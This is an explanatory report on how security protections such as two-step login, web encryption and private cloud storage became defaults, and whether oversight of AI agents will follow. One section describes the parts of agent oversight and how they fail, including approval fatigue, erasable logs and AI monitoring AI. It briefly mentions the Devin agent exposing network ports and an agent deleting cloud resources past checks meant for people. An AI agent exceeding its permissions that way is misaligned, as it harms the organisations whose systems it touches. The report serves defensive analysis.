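# How infrastructure security measures became defaults, and whether oversight of AI agents will follow

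## What is a security default, and what would one for AI agents be?

A security default is the protection a computer system gives a person or organisation without their choosing anything. Infrastructure, the shared layer of networks, cloud platforms and operating systems on which other software runs, has gained many such defaults, most of them late. Web encryption, narrow cloud permissions, checks on every request inside a company's network and the isolation of packaged programs all began as options that most people skipped. Ways to limit and monitor AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools, also exist, but users often have to find them and switch them on.

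### Four stages, and the case of two-step login

A security measure can be at one of four stages. It is *available* if users can get it by looking for it, and *recommended* if the vendor or some authority urges them to use it. It is *on by default* if users have it until they switch it off. It is *required*, or mandated, if a law, a contract or a platform's rules stop them from simply switching it off.

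Two-step login, which security people call multifactor authentication, has been through all four. After the password, the system asks for a second proof, such as a code on the user's phone, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. Google launched it for ordinary users in 2011. Seven years later, fewer than one active Google account in ten had it on, according to *Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication* (Dark Reading, 2018), and a Google engineer said the company had not pushed harder because of usability. After years of encouraging people to use it, Google decided to enrol 150 million accounts automatically before the end of 2021 (Fortune, 2021). *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had passed that number and that break-ins among those users had halved. It gave no comparison group, so other causes may account for part of the fall.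 By November 2024 some 70% of Google's users had two-step login, and *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, 2024) announced that the company would require it of all its cloud customers during 2025.

Microsoft's figures separate the stages better, because the company changed roughly one thing at a time. In 2017, 0.7% of the monthly users of its business login service used two-step login. Microsoft stopped charging for it in 2018, and over the next year the share rose to 1.8%. The company estimated that full adoption was then another 50 years away, though a straight line through its two figures puts it nearer 90. In 2019 it switched two-step login on by default for every new tenant (one organisation's own area of the Microsoft cloud). More than 80% of those tenants left it on, and overall use passed 25%, though the shift to remote work during the pandemic also helped. Microsoft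 began extending the default to older tenants in 2022, and by 2023 overall use was just over 37%.

More than 94% of the older tenants kept the setting. This is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because Microsoft mostly chose customers who had never changed their security settings. Inertia explains a good part of the result. But defaults work through inertia, and on these numbers it increased adoption far more than making the setting free did.

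The last stage came with Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Customers can postpone the requirement but, according to Microsoft's documentation, cannot opt out, even for the emergency accounts that administrators keep as a last resort. By March 2025 the rule covered sign-ins to the Azure web portal for all tenants, and that October Microsoft began extending it to command-line and programming tools. It does not cover Azure's separate cloud for the US government or "workload identities", the accounts that programs rather than people use to sign in.

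A measure doesn't have to go through the stages in order. In 2013, Microsoft went more or less straight to requiring two-step login on its consumer accounts, over the objections of employees who expected users to hate it. It could do this because it set the rules for consumer accounts, whereas each business customer set its own. Account hijacking fell by more than 80% and customer retention rose.

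A mandate on one party can be a default for another. In the early 1960s, a driver who wanted a seat belt had to buy the webbing and drill the holes. Later, carmakers had to fit belts in every model, but drivers could still leave them unbuckled.

### Three design principles from 1975

The case for safe defaults is older than most of the infrastructure discussed here. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing mechanisms that control what users and programs can access, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Three of them recur often in later security practice.

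*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator gets a rule wrong in such a system, somebody with a legitimate need is turned away and complains, and the administrator fixes it. In a system that admits everybody except those on a blocklist, the same mistake lets an intruder in, and nothing in normal use reveals it. "Default" has a narrower sense here than in the four stages. For Saltzer and Schroeder it means no access, while a product's default is whatever the vendor ships, which may let everyone in.

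*Least privilege* means that every program and every user has only the permissions the job needs. At an airline, for example, a booking clerk can make or cancel a reservation for a passenger whose name the clerk can supply, but only the boarding staff can print the whole passenger list. This limits the damage from accidents, and when someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer suspects.

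*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, repair and shutdown. The system needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Reusing earlier results to save time is risky, because an employee whose access ended this morning may still get in on the basis of yesterday's check.

Two other ideas in the paper are relevant to AI agents. One is "psychological acceptability", which requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. The other is recording break-ins instead of preventing them. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about this, since an intruder clever enough to get in may also be able to erase the record.

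This knowledge was public, but for a long time it changed little. According to the same paper, many of the most widely used commercial systems of 1975 had no protection against a determined user. Windows 95 and 98 still shipped with little or no security support, and most programs on Windows NT ran with an administrator's full powers, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

### Why useful measures stay optional

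That description of Windows comes from Anderson, who argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad engineering. His best evidence is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, so a shortage of money cannot explain the difference, although a comparison between countries is not a controlled experiment. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore concluded more generally that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them are not the people who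 suffer from the failure.

The same gap shows up among ordinary users. In an example Anderson borrowed from the economist Hal Varian, someone might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but refuse to pay even $1 to stop it from being used in an attack on Amazon, because the harm would fall on Amazon.

Software companies have a further reason to leave protection out. A new platform needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. So the vendor ships the platform without strict security and promises to fix it later. Anderson and Moore add that once the vendor has captured the market, it may build in more security than customers want, because the extra security makes it harder for them to leave.

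Another problem is that some protections are of little use until many others have adopted them, and if everyone waits, nobody starts. Anderson and Moore point to two that avoided this problem, SSH (encrypted remote login) and IPsec (encryption of traffic between networks). Both were useful to a firm on its own premises, whatever other firms did.

Buyers usually cannot tell good security from bad. Anderson explains the effect of this with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, in which 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers have an even chance of getting either, so they offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price drops to $1,000. Secure software has the same problem as the good cars, because it costs more to make and customers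 have no grounds for paying more. Independent testing could help, but under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor picks and pays the evaluator, which gives it an incentive to choose a lenient one.

Lastly, most people never look at their settings. When Microsoft explained why it was extending its default to older tenants, it said many organisations did not know the protections existed. An optional measure can't protect customers who don't know about it, however good or cheap it is.

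These reasons suggest several questions about any measure that moved from optional to default. Who paid for it, and who gained? Who held the control point, meaning a product or service that few organisations run and most use passes through, such as a browser or a cloud platform? What triggered the change? The trigger may have been a forcing event, meaning an incident after which an optional measure becomes default or mandatory. How long did the change take?

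For two-step login, Microsoft gave up a fee and users spent a few more seconds signing in. Account holders benefited, as did the companies, which had fewer hijacked accounts to deal with. Google and Microsoft each controlled a login page that all its users had to go through. Upadhyay justified Google's requirement by pointing to ongoing phishing and password theft, and did not cite a specific breach. Google began enrolling users automatically ten years after it launched two-step login, and required it for cloud customers about four years after that.

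### What an AI agent is, and the six parts of overseeing one

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, browsing or sending email, over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI because they act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. If a chatbot writes a destructive program, it does no damage until a person runs it, but an agent can run the program itself.

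Whether an AI system counts as an agent is partly a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little human input, pursue a broad goal, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely worded requests across different tasks. In practice, pursuing a broad goal meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

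The principles of 1975 also apply to AI agents, though less easily. Access control normally attaches permissions to a program whose job is known in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model is not a program in that sense. Its job is whatever the user types next, so nobody can list the necessary permissions beforehand. Agent providers advise users to enable tools only as they need them, which amounts to applying least privilege by hand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) restates complete mediation for agents as a requirement that every request from the untrusted part of the system go through a separate checker that cannot be bypassed. The paper also sorts known attacks by the principles they violate, with the exposure of network ports by Devin, an AI coding agent, under least privilege and an account takeover at DeepSeek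 under complete mediation.

Agent oversight, the whole set of measures by which people limit, watch, approve, record and stop what an agent does, divides into six parts.

| Part | What it does | What users would get by default |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Restricts the files, accounts and tools within the agent's reach | A new agent starts with almost nothing, and the user adds to it |
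| Isolation | Confines the agent's actions to a sandbox, a restricted environment | The agent's code runs away from the user's own files and network |
| Human approval | Holds an action until a person accepts it | The agent pauses before payments, deletions and outgoing messages |
| Activity logs | Record what the agent did and when | Recording begins with the first action, out of the agent's reach |
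| Automated monitoring | Checks actions as they happen and raises an alarm | Some other program watches every session |
| Means to stop the agent | Halt it and cut off its access | Each agent has its own working stop control |

Five of the six correspond fairly closely to principles on Bengio and colleagues' list of ten for managing agents: least privilege, human oversight, auditability, runtime assurance and interruptibility. They include the sixth, isolation, among their research priorities instead.

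A part can be switched on by default and still not work. Approval by default can produce approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests accept them without reading, a failure of psychological acceptability. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt about records that an intruder can erase also applies to logs. On monitoring, Bengio and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the overseer.

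Each part can be at a different stage, even within one product. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents for office tasks, asked for human approval by default at the end of 2025, although agents that started automatically could run without it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent in the same product. Buyers face the used-car problem here too, because 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 products had no public information. A customer comparing two agents cannot tell whether a blank entry means the protection is missing or only undisclosed.

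The stage can also depend on who is acting. Azure's two-step rule exempts the accounts that programs use. An agent with such an account and broad enough permissions can therefore delete a company's cloud resources without the second check that Microsoft requires of the company's employees.

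## How did encryption become the normal state of the web?

In 2015, Chrome users opened between 30% and 45% of pages over an encrypted connection, depending on their operating system. By about 2020, the share had reached 95% to 99%, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The encryption itself was already some twenty years old in 2015, so a new invention doesn't explain the rise.

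### What TLS does

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, sends everything as readable text. Anyone who runs a network along the way, such as a café or an internet provider, can read or change the page. HTTPS sends the same messages through TLS (Transport Layer Security), a protocol that encrypts them and lets the browser check which site it has reached.

TLS relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The website keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key, which they can use to check a signature made with the private one. The browser still needs to know that a public key belongs to, say, example.org. For this it uses a *certificate*, a small file that ties the key to the domain name. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to check such claims, signs the certificate.

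A connection then goes as follows:

1. The browser contacts the server, lists the encryption methods it supports and sends its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own half, its certificate and a signature made with its private key.
3. The browser checks that the certificate names the right domain, has not expired and carries the signature of an authority it trusts. The server's own signature shows that it holds the private key and has not simply copied somebody else's certificate.
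4. Each side combines the two halves into the same secret session key, which an eavesdropper who saw both halves cannot work out. They encrypt everything from then on, and if anyone alters a message on the way, the receiving side notices and rejects it.

The opening exchange is called the handshake, and the rest is the encrypted session. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) sets out the limits of TLS. Someone watching the network can often still see the site's name and the length of the messages, and TLS does nothing about flaws in the website itself.

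### Why most sites did without it

Netscape, an early browser company, introduced HTTPS around 1994, mainly for payments and passwords. Fifteen years later, most sites still used it for little else. Every major browser supported it, so only site operators had to do any work to enable it.

Getting and maintaining the certificate a website needs for encryption used to be expensive and laborious, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), a paper by the founders of the free certificate authority of that name. In 2015 the five largest authorities that sold certificates charged an average of $178 a year for one covering a single domain name, and $766 for one that also covered its subdomains. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, and they had to repeat the job every year or so. In 2013 fewer than half of the certificates on web servers were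 configured correctly, and owners let about a fifth of trusted certificates lapse. One company, StartCom, offered free certificates for non-commercial sites from 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. That became a problem in 2014, when Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, forced many sites to cancel theirs.

Site owners also worried that encryption would slow their servers down, although by 2019 Aas and colleagues considered the extra load negligible for typical uses.

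Sites that carried advertising had another difficulty. If an encrypted page loads a script or a picture over plain HTTP, an attacker can tamper with that piece, so browsers either block it or stop showing the page as secure. Felt and colleagues found that loading the Washington Post's home page involved 262 requests to 41 different web addresses. Such a publisher could not switch cleanly until its advertising networks and other suppliers had switched too, which is a version of the waiting problem that Anderson and Moore described.

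The incentives were poor as well. The site owner paid for encryption, while most of the risk of going without fell on visitors.

### Scares, standards and an order, 2010 to 2015

Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010, the same month it disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Until then, encrypting the whole session had been an optional setting.

That October the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. Many sites then encrypted only the login page. Once a user had logged in, the site recognised the browser by a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends with every request, and the cookie travelled unencrypted. On an open Wi-Fi network, Firesheep collected other people's cookies and listed their accounts in a sidebar, where the user could click on an account to open it. Specialists had known about this attack for years,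 but Firesheep let anyone carry it out. Gmail had switched to HTTPS by default nine months before Firesheep appeared, but the tool may have sped up the change at other sites. Twitter made HTTPS its default in February 2012.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the agency's bulk collection of internet traffic. In May 2014 the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published a short policy document, RFC 7258, in which it classed pervasive monitoring as an attack and asked protocol designers to counter it where they could. The RFC put no obligation on website operators.

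Companies as well as governments interfered with traffic. Felt and colleagues cite cases from 2014 and 2015 that brought tampering and surveillance to public attention: advertisements inserted into web pages on behalf of cable companies, tracking identifiers that Verizon added to its mobile customers' web requests, and China's "Great Cannon", which injected malicious code into unencrypted traffic. These cases gave sites a reason to encrypt even if they held no secrets, since the owner of a recipe page, for example, would not want anyone to add advertisements or malicious code to it.

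In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results. The company called this "a very lightweight signal", and none of the studies discussed here measures its effect.

The US government went further in June 2015, when White House memorandum M-15-13 required all federal web servers to support and enforce HTTPS. The memorandum also required HSTS, a setting that makes browsers use only HTTPS with a site for a stated period and stops users from clicking past certificate warnings. 18F, a federal digital-services team, scanned about 1,000 live executive-branch .gov domains roughly once a week from June 2015 to January 2017. The share with HSTS rose from 2% to 43%, jumping sharply in December 2016, just before the memorandum's deadline.

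Federal agencies probably would not have adopted HSTS on that scale without the order. In October 2016, only about 3% of the million most visited sites worldwide used it. Cheaper certificates cannot explain the difference, because HSTS is a setting that costs nothing. 18F was hardly neutral, since it had helped agencies comply, and federal agencies differ from ordinary websites in many ways, but the gap between the federal figure of 43% and 3% is wide enough to allow for a lot of error. The order's weakness was that it covered only one government's sites, and the rest of the web had no such deadline.

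### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate without a person

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. It grew out of two projects, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the other at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The two projects merged in May 2013, a month before the first story on the Snowden leaks, so the leaks could not have prompted the project.

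Its certificates are free because no employee handles them. The work happens through ACME, a protocol that the founders designed for the purpose and that later became an IETF standard:

1. A program on the web server, called an ACME client, creates a key pair for an account and registers with Let's Encrypt.
2. The client asks for a certificate for example.org.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that includes a random string. In the commonest version, the client has to put a file at a set address on example.org, containing that string and a fingerprint of the account's key.
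4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the contents are right, whoever holds the account must also control the website.
5. The client sends the public key that the site will use. Let's Encrypt first enters a preliminary certificate in public logs, where domain owners can look for certificates they never asked for, and then signs and returns the real one.
6. The client installs the certificate, and goes through the process again before it expires.

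A client can also prove control of a domain by adding a record to the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, clients completed 266 million challenges, 86% of them using the file.

Free certificates and automation depended on each other. Checking millions of applications by hand would have cost too much for Let's Encrypt to give certificates away, and charging for them would have required a person at the applicant's end to make the payment. Automation also removed a source of error, because Let's Encrypt's staff cannot issue certificates by hand or make exceptions.

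The check in step 4 usually travels over plain HTTP, because the site may not have a certificate yet, so an attacker who can divert traffic near the site can answer the challenge and obtain a certificate for somebody else's domain. To counter this, Let's Encrypt makes the request from several parts of the internet at once. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reported plans to raise the number of requests from five to seven in November 2026.

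A certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, many of them with certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues reply that a certificate authority cannot see what a site publishes from day to day, and that browsers and search engines are better placed to block fraud. Let's Encrypt used to check domains against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but it stopped doing so.

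Many site owners never ran an ACME client themselves. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and cPanel, a control panel that many hosts give their customers, requested certificates for about half of the domain names Let's Encrypt covered. Customers of hosts such as Squarespace and Wix got HTTPS automatically.

### Browsers make HTTP less attractive

Browser makers pushed site owners to encrypt in two ways, the earlier of which was to withhold features. Chrome and Firefox allowed only encrypted pages to use certain new functions, such as service workers, which let a site keep working offline. In April 2016 Chrome also stopped unencrypted pages from asking for the user's location. Without these restrictions, an attacker on the network could have abused the functions through a page the user trusted. The restrictions also meant that sites had to encrypt to use the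 newest features.

Browsers later encouraged encryption by warning visitors about unencrypted pages. For years they had marked HTTPS pages with a padlock and left HTTP pages unmarked. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page. Chrome then extended its "Not secure" label in steps, and from July 2018 it appeared on every HTTP page.

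Chrome could hardly have started with that last step because, as Felt and colleagues point out, people may stop noticing a frightening sign if they see it all the time. The label depended on HTTP already being fairly rare, so it was partly a result of the move away from HTTP that it was meant to bring about.

### How much of the web changed, and when

How much of the web is encrypted depends on what one counts. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and open the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other goes back to Google after every result, which raises the figure to 50%. Felt and colleagues therefore combined usage data from Chrome and Firefox, scans of web servers, and traffic on one network link in Japan.

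| What Felt and colleagues measured | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 100 top sites outside Google: HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) |
| About a million sites: HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) |
| About a million sites: HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) |
| Web traffic on the Japanese link | about 20% (January 2014) | about 40% (January 2017) |

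"By default" here means that the site sends visitors to the encrypted version even if they request the unencrypted one. In February 2017, only a tenth of the million sites did so, but more than half of page loads on desktop computers were already encrypted. Both figures can be true because a few very large sites account for much of what people view. Chrome users on Windows loaded 63% of pages over HTTPS in the United States, compared with 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could not explain why the shares in Japan and South Korea were so much lower.

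They predicted that the top sites would be almost entirely encrypted within a year and a half, and that smaller sites would need five more years unless some tool or hosting service brought a breakthrough.

Firefox's data cover a longer period. In *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (2025), Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues report that the encrypted share of page loads rose from below 30% in 2014 to above 80% at the end of 2024, doubling between 2016 and 2019. The older method of counting missed some encrypted loads. New measurements from more than 140 million users in January 2025 showed that 90.4% of page loads used HTTPS from the start and that browsers upgraded another 1.7%. Most of the rest went to devices on the user's own network, such as routers, and ordinary unencrypted web pages made up only 2.4% of page loads. HTTPS use varied widely by location, at 96.8% in North America,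 80.5% in Africa and 51.2% in Sudan.

The best evidence on smaller sites comes from *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), which is based on a scan of the million most popular sites on 31 August 2017. Of the top 10,000 sites, 60% supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the remaining 990,000. A site's age barely helped predict whether it supported HTTPS, so the web was not simply improving as new sites replaced old ones. Its server software barely helped either, even though owners of sites on Apache and Nginx, the two most common server programs, could use Certbot to install a free certificate with a simple command.

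The hosting company did matter. Among the smaller sites, 80.6% of those on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, against 23.8% on GoDaddy and 25.4% of those that ran their own servers. To see why, the researchers signed up with eight hosts as ordinary customers. Cloudflare and the French host OVH switched HTTPS on for every new site at no charge. GoDaddy left it out of its cheapest website builder and charged extra for it on other products. Certbot was free and fairly easy to use, but site owners had to obtain it themselves, and judging by these figures, that extra step made a large difference to HTTPS adoption.

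This is a correlation, and people who care about security may be more likely to choose Cloudflare. OVH also enabled HTTPS automatically but reached only 49.2%, perhaps because many of its customers had older sites or rented bare servers. Still, the differences are large and consistent with what happened with Microsoft's two-step login, where removing the fee achieved much less than changing the default.

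### Free certificates, browser pressure or surveillance news?

Let's Encrypt usually gets the credit for the spread of encryption, and by number of sites it deserves it. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates and had more in force than all other authorities combined. Price mattered to small sites. In Mirian and colleagues' data, 29% of the smaller sites that changed certificate authority moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of the top 10,000.

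Let's Encrypt directly contributed little to the growth in encrypted page loads. In March 2017, just after encrypted pages had become the majority on desktop computers, its certificates accounted for 0.44% of full handshakes among people testing the beta version of Firefox. In January 2019 the figure was still only 3.6%. Beta testers are not typical users, and handshakes are not page loads, but no plausible correction for these differences would make Let's Encrypt the main cause of the majority. The big sites had bought their certificates from commercial authorities. Even among sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and ended up with Let's Encrypt, three-quarters had previously used HTTPS with another authority.

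Free certificates probably had a larger effect indirectly. Chrome would have found it hard to label every small club's or bakery's website "Not secure" while a certificate cost $178 a year. Once certificates were free and many hosts installed them automatically, browsers could pressure all websites to use encryption.

Withheld features probably did more than the labels to move large sites to encryption, because they came earlier. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among top sites to public demand and the wish to use HTTPS-only features, although this is their interpretation and they did not test it. The labels came too late to explain the first half of the rise. They may explain a good part of the second half, since the encrypted share kept climbing quickly after 2017. But free certificates were spreading through hosting companies in the same years, and these data cannot separate the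 two effects. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list the possible causes without choosing among them.

The effect of the Snowden disclosures is the hardest to judge. Chrome's series in Felt and colleagues' paper begins in July 2014 and the Japanese traffic series in January 2014, so neither covers the period before the disclosures. Growth seems to have begun already. Other researchers found that the number of top-million sites with certificates rose 23% between 2012 and 2013, and Gmail's switch and the founding of Let's Encrypt also came before the first story. The disclosures plainly changed the priorities of standards writers, and they may well have influenced engineers at large companies, whose decisions affected a great many page loads. They are much less likely to have persuaded the owners of small shops' websites, many of whom got HTTPS later from a hosting company without asking for it.

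The best explanation is that different parts of the web adopted encryption for different reasons. Large companies encrypted early, partly in response to attacks and embarrassment and partly to gain access to new browser features. Small sites followed when hosts made encryption free and automatic, and the remaining sites switched in response to browser warnings. No single incident forced the change, and no law required it except on government sites. Donors and sponsors paid for much of the free encryption, and a handful of browser makers and hosting companies controlled the software and services that sites depended on.

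### Chrome's new default and shorter certificates

After 2020 the encrypted share in Chrome hardly changed. The remaining unencrypted pages were still a danger, because an attacker needs only one of them to send a visitor to a malicious page. Since 2022 Chrome had offered a stricter setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", which tries HTTPS first and asks the user's permission before opening an unencrypted page. Firefox has a similar setting, but Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million users ever switched it on, and about a third of them switched it off again.

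Google made Chrome's setting the default in October 2026, as planned. On 21 October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that it was on for all users. They write that the "Not secure" label had not been enough because people overlook it and it never appears when an HTTP address redirects immediately to an encrypted page. Most importantly, the label appears only after the connection has already exposed the user's data.

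Frequent warnings can cause approval fatigue, so Google tested how often this one would appear. In a trial with a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google kept warnings infrequent partly by not repeating them for sites a person visits regularly. It also excluded private addresses, such as a home router's 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers share that address, so no authority can certify who owns it. Users can still turn the setting off.

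Site owners have less choice about certificates. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate. Apple proposed the change, according to *The HTTPS padlock is about to need renewing eight times a year* (Heaton, 2026). The maximum was 398 days until March 2026, when it fell to 200. It drops to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029.

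A shorter certificate lifetime limits the damage if someone steals a private key. Authorities can cancel a stolen key's certificate, but some browsers and other programs never check for cancellations, so expiry is more dependable. A long-lived certificate also relies on an old check of who controls the domain, which may have changed hands since. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same danger in reusing earlier results.

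Let's Encrypt's schedule is slightly ahead of the rule. Its default certificate lifetime falls from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and, as heise online's *Web PKI* reports, to 45 on 16 February 2028. ISRG, the non-profit that runs the service, is also reducing how long a proof of domain control stays valid, from 30 days to 7 hours by 2028.

These limits make automatic renewal, once a convenience, almost a requirement. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026) explains that Let's Encrypt originally chose 90 days because that was short enough to push people towards automatic renewal but long enough for those who still had to renew by hand. Someone who renews by hand every six weeks will sooner or later forget. Heaton expects most of the trouble to come from systems that few people think of as websites, such as the login page of an office telephone system.

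The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2026) state that its rules become mandatory for certificate authorities only when the suppliers of software such as browsers adopt and enforce them. A browser maker can also act alone. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of one common type, ECDSA P-256. The change is part of a faster move towards encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Affected site owners have a little over three months to get a new certificate, and if they miss the date, Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

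## Why is least privilege only partly the default in the cloud?

Least privilege is harder to make a default than encryption. A browser maker can require encryption without knowing what is on a web page, but applying least privilege requires knowing what each person or program needs to do, and a cloud company usually doesn't know that. Cloud companies have introduced defaults, some of them slowly, for a few protections that suit nearly every customer, and have left most decisions about permissions to the customers.

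### How a cloud platform decides who may do what

A company that uses a cloud platform rents storage and computers and controls them by sending requests over the internet. The platform's identity and access management (IAM) system allows or refuses each request. Most examples here come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, whose customers' mishaps are unusually well documented.

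A request comes from an identity and asks for an action on a resource, such as a file. Customers control requests with *policies*, short pieces of text that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources. They can attach a policy to an identity or to a resource. In outline, according to AWS (2025), the decision goes like this:

1. IAM establishes which identity sent the request. It may belong to a person, or it may be a *role*, an identity that a program takes on temporarily.
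2. IAM collects all the policies that apply and looks for a denial. A single explicit denial settles the matter, whatever the other policies allow.
3. IAM checks any ceilings that the organisation has set, such as a list of services that an account may use at all. A ceiling grants nothing, but IAM normally refuses requests that go beyond it.
4. IAM looks for a policy that allows this action on this resource. If there isn't one, it refuses the request.

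A new identity in a cloud account can do nothing until someone grants it permissions, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by a fail-safe default. The exception is the root user, which comes with the account and has full access from the start.

Suppose a shop runs a program that copies its sales database every night into a storage folder called "nightly". The administrator could give the program full access to all the shop's storage, permission only to write to that folder, or full access with an explicit denial of deletions in that folder.

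| Request from the backup program | Full storage access | Full access, with deletions in "nightly" denied | Write access to "nightly" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save tonight's copy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete last month's copies | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read customer records in another folder | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Open the storage to the public | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

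On an ordinary night the program makes only the first request, so the administrator would notice no difference between the three. The difference appears if an intruder takes over the program.

Even the narrowest policy would let an intruder ruin last month's copies by overwriting them, because a new file on Amazon's storage service replaces an old one of the same name. The shop can guard against this by setting the storage to keep earlier versions. The policy also doesn't let the program read the copies back, so someone else needs permission to restore the database after a failure. To write this policy well, the administrator needed information AWS doesn't have: where the copies go, what they are named and who restores them.

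### How private storage kept becoming public

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. Buckets have been private by default since the service began in 2006, but customers could open them to the whole internet with either a bucket policy or an access control list, an older way of specifying who may use a bucket or file. Some customers have good reason to do this, such as publishing a website.

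Around 2017, researchers kept finding cloud storage buckets that companies had made public by mistake. TechBeacon names Verizon, Viacom, Dow Jones, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton among the owners. At Accenture, a consulting firm, anyone could have downloaded more than 137 gigabytes of data, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords, according to Fortune (2018).

Comments that TechBeacon collected from practitioners suggest how private buckets became public. The maker of one firm's ticketing software insisted that the bucket be completely public, and said this was not a serious problem because nobody knew the address. A popular add-on for connecting websites to S3 made every file publicly readable unless the developer changed a setting. Others seem to have thought that "public" meant their colleagues on the same AWS account. These anonymous anecdotes cannot show how common each mistake was,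 but they do show that the default of a product built on S3 could undo Amazon's safe default.

Amazon first tried warnings. In November 2017 it began marking public buckets with an orange label and listing them before other buckets. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concluded that none of that year's changes seemed to work. In August 2018 a researcher found that Spyfone, which sold surveillance software to parents, had left several terabytes of photos in a public bucket.

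That November Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a free set of four switches, two for access control lists and two for bucket policies. In each pair, one switch rejects new attempts to make something public and the other overrides public access that already exists. An administrator can set them for one bucket or a whole account, and nobody can undo the account's setting from an individual bucket. With the switches on, a careless policy doesn't expose the data unless someone also deliberately turns them off.

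At first, Amazon turned the switches on by default only for buckets that customers created by hand in the AWS console, its web interface, as AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* explains. Buckets created by programs and templates, which companies use to set up storage in bulk, still lacked the block. Amazon extended the default to buckets created this way almost four and a half years later. It announced the change on 13 December 2022, began applying it on 5 April 2023 and had covered every region by 28 April (AWS, 2023).

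Amazon has never said why this last step took so long. The most likely reason is that it would break customers' software. A person who creates a bucket by hand can see the new setting and change it, but a script written in 2016 to create a bucket and then open it to the public would fail. AWS's *Heads-Up*, the notice of the change, warned that such attempts would get an "Access Denied" error and told customers to review their code, scripts and templates. One of TechBeacon's commenters had already pointed out in 2018 that an application may depend on a public bucket because its developers never built in a way for it to identify itself, and that the part responsible is often hard to find.

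Incentives probably mattered as well. Customers would complain to Amazon if it broke their applications, but when a customer exposed a bucket, most of the harm fell on the people whose data was in it.

Yet AWS (2022) wrote that only a few applications require public buckets, and those can still have them if the customer removes the block. Microsoft made a similar change to its storage accounts in November 2023.

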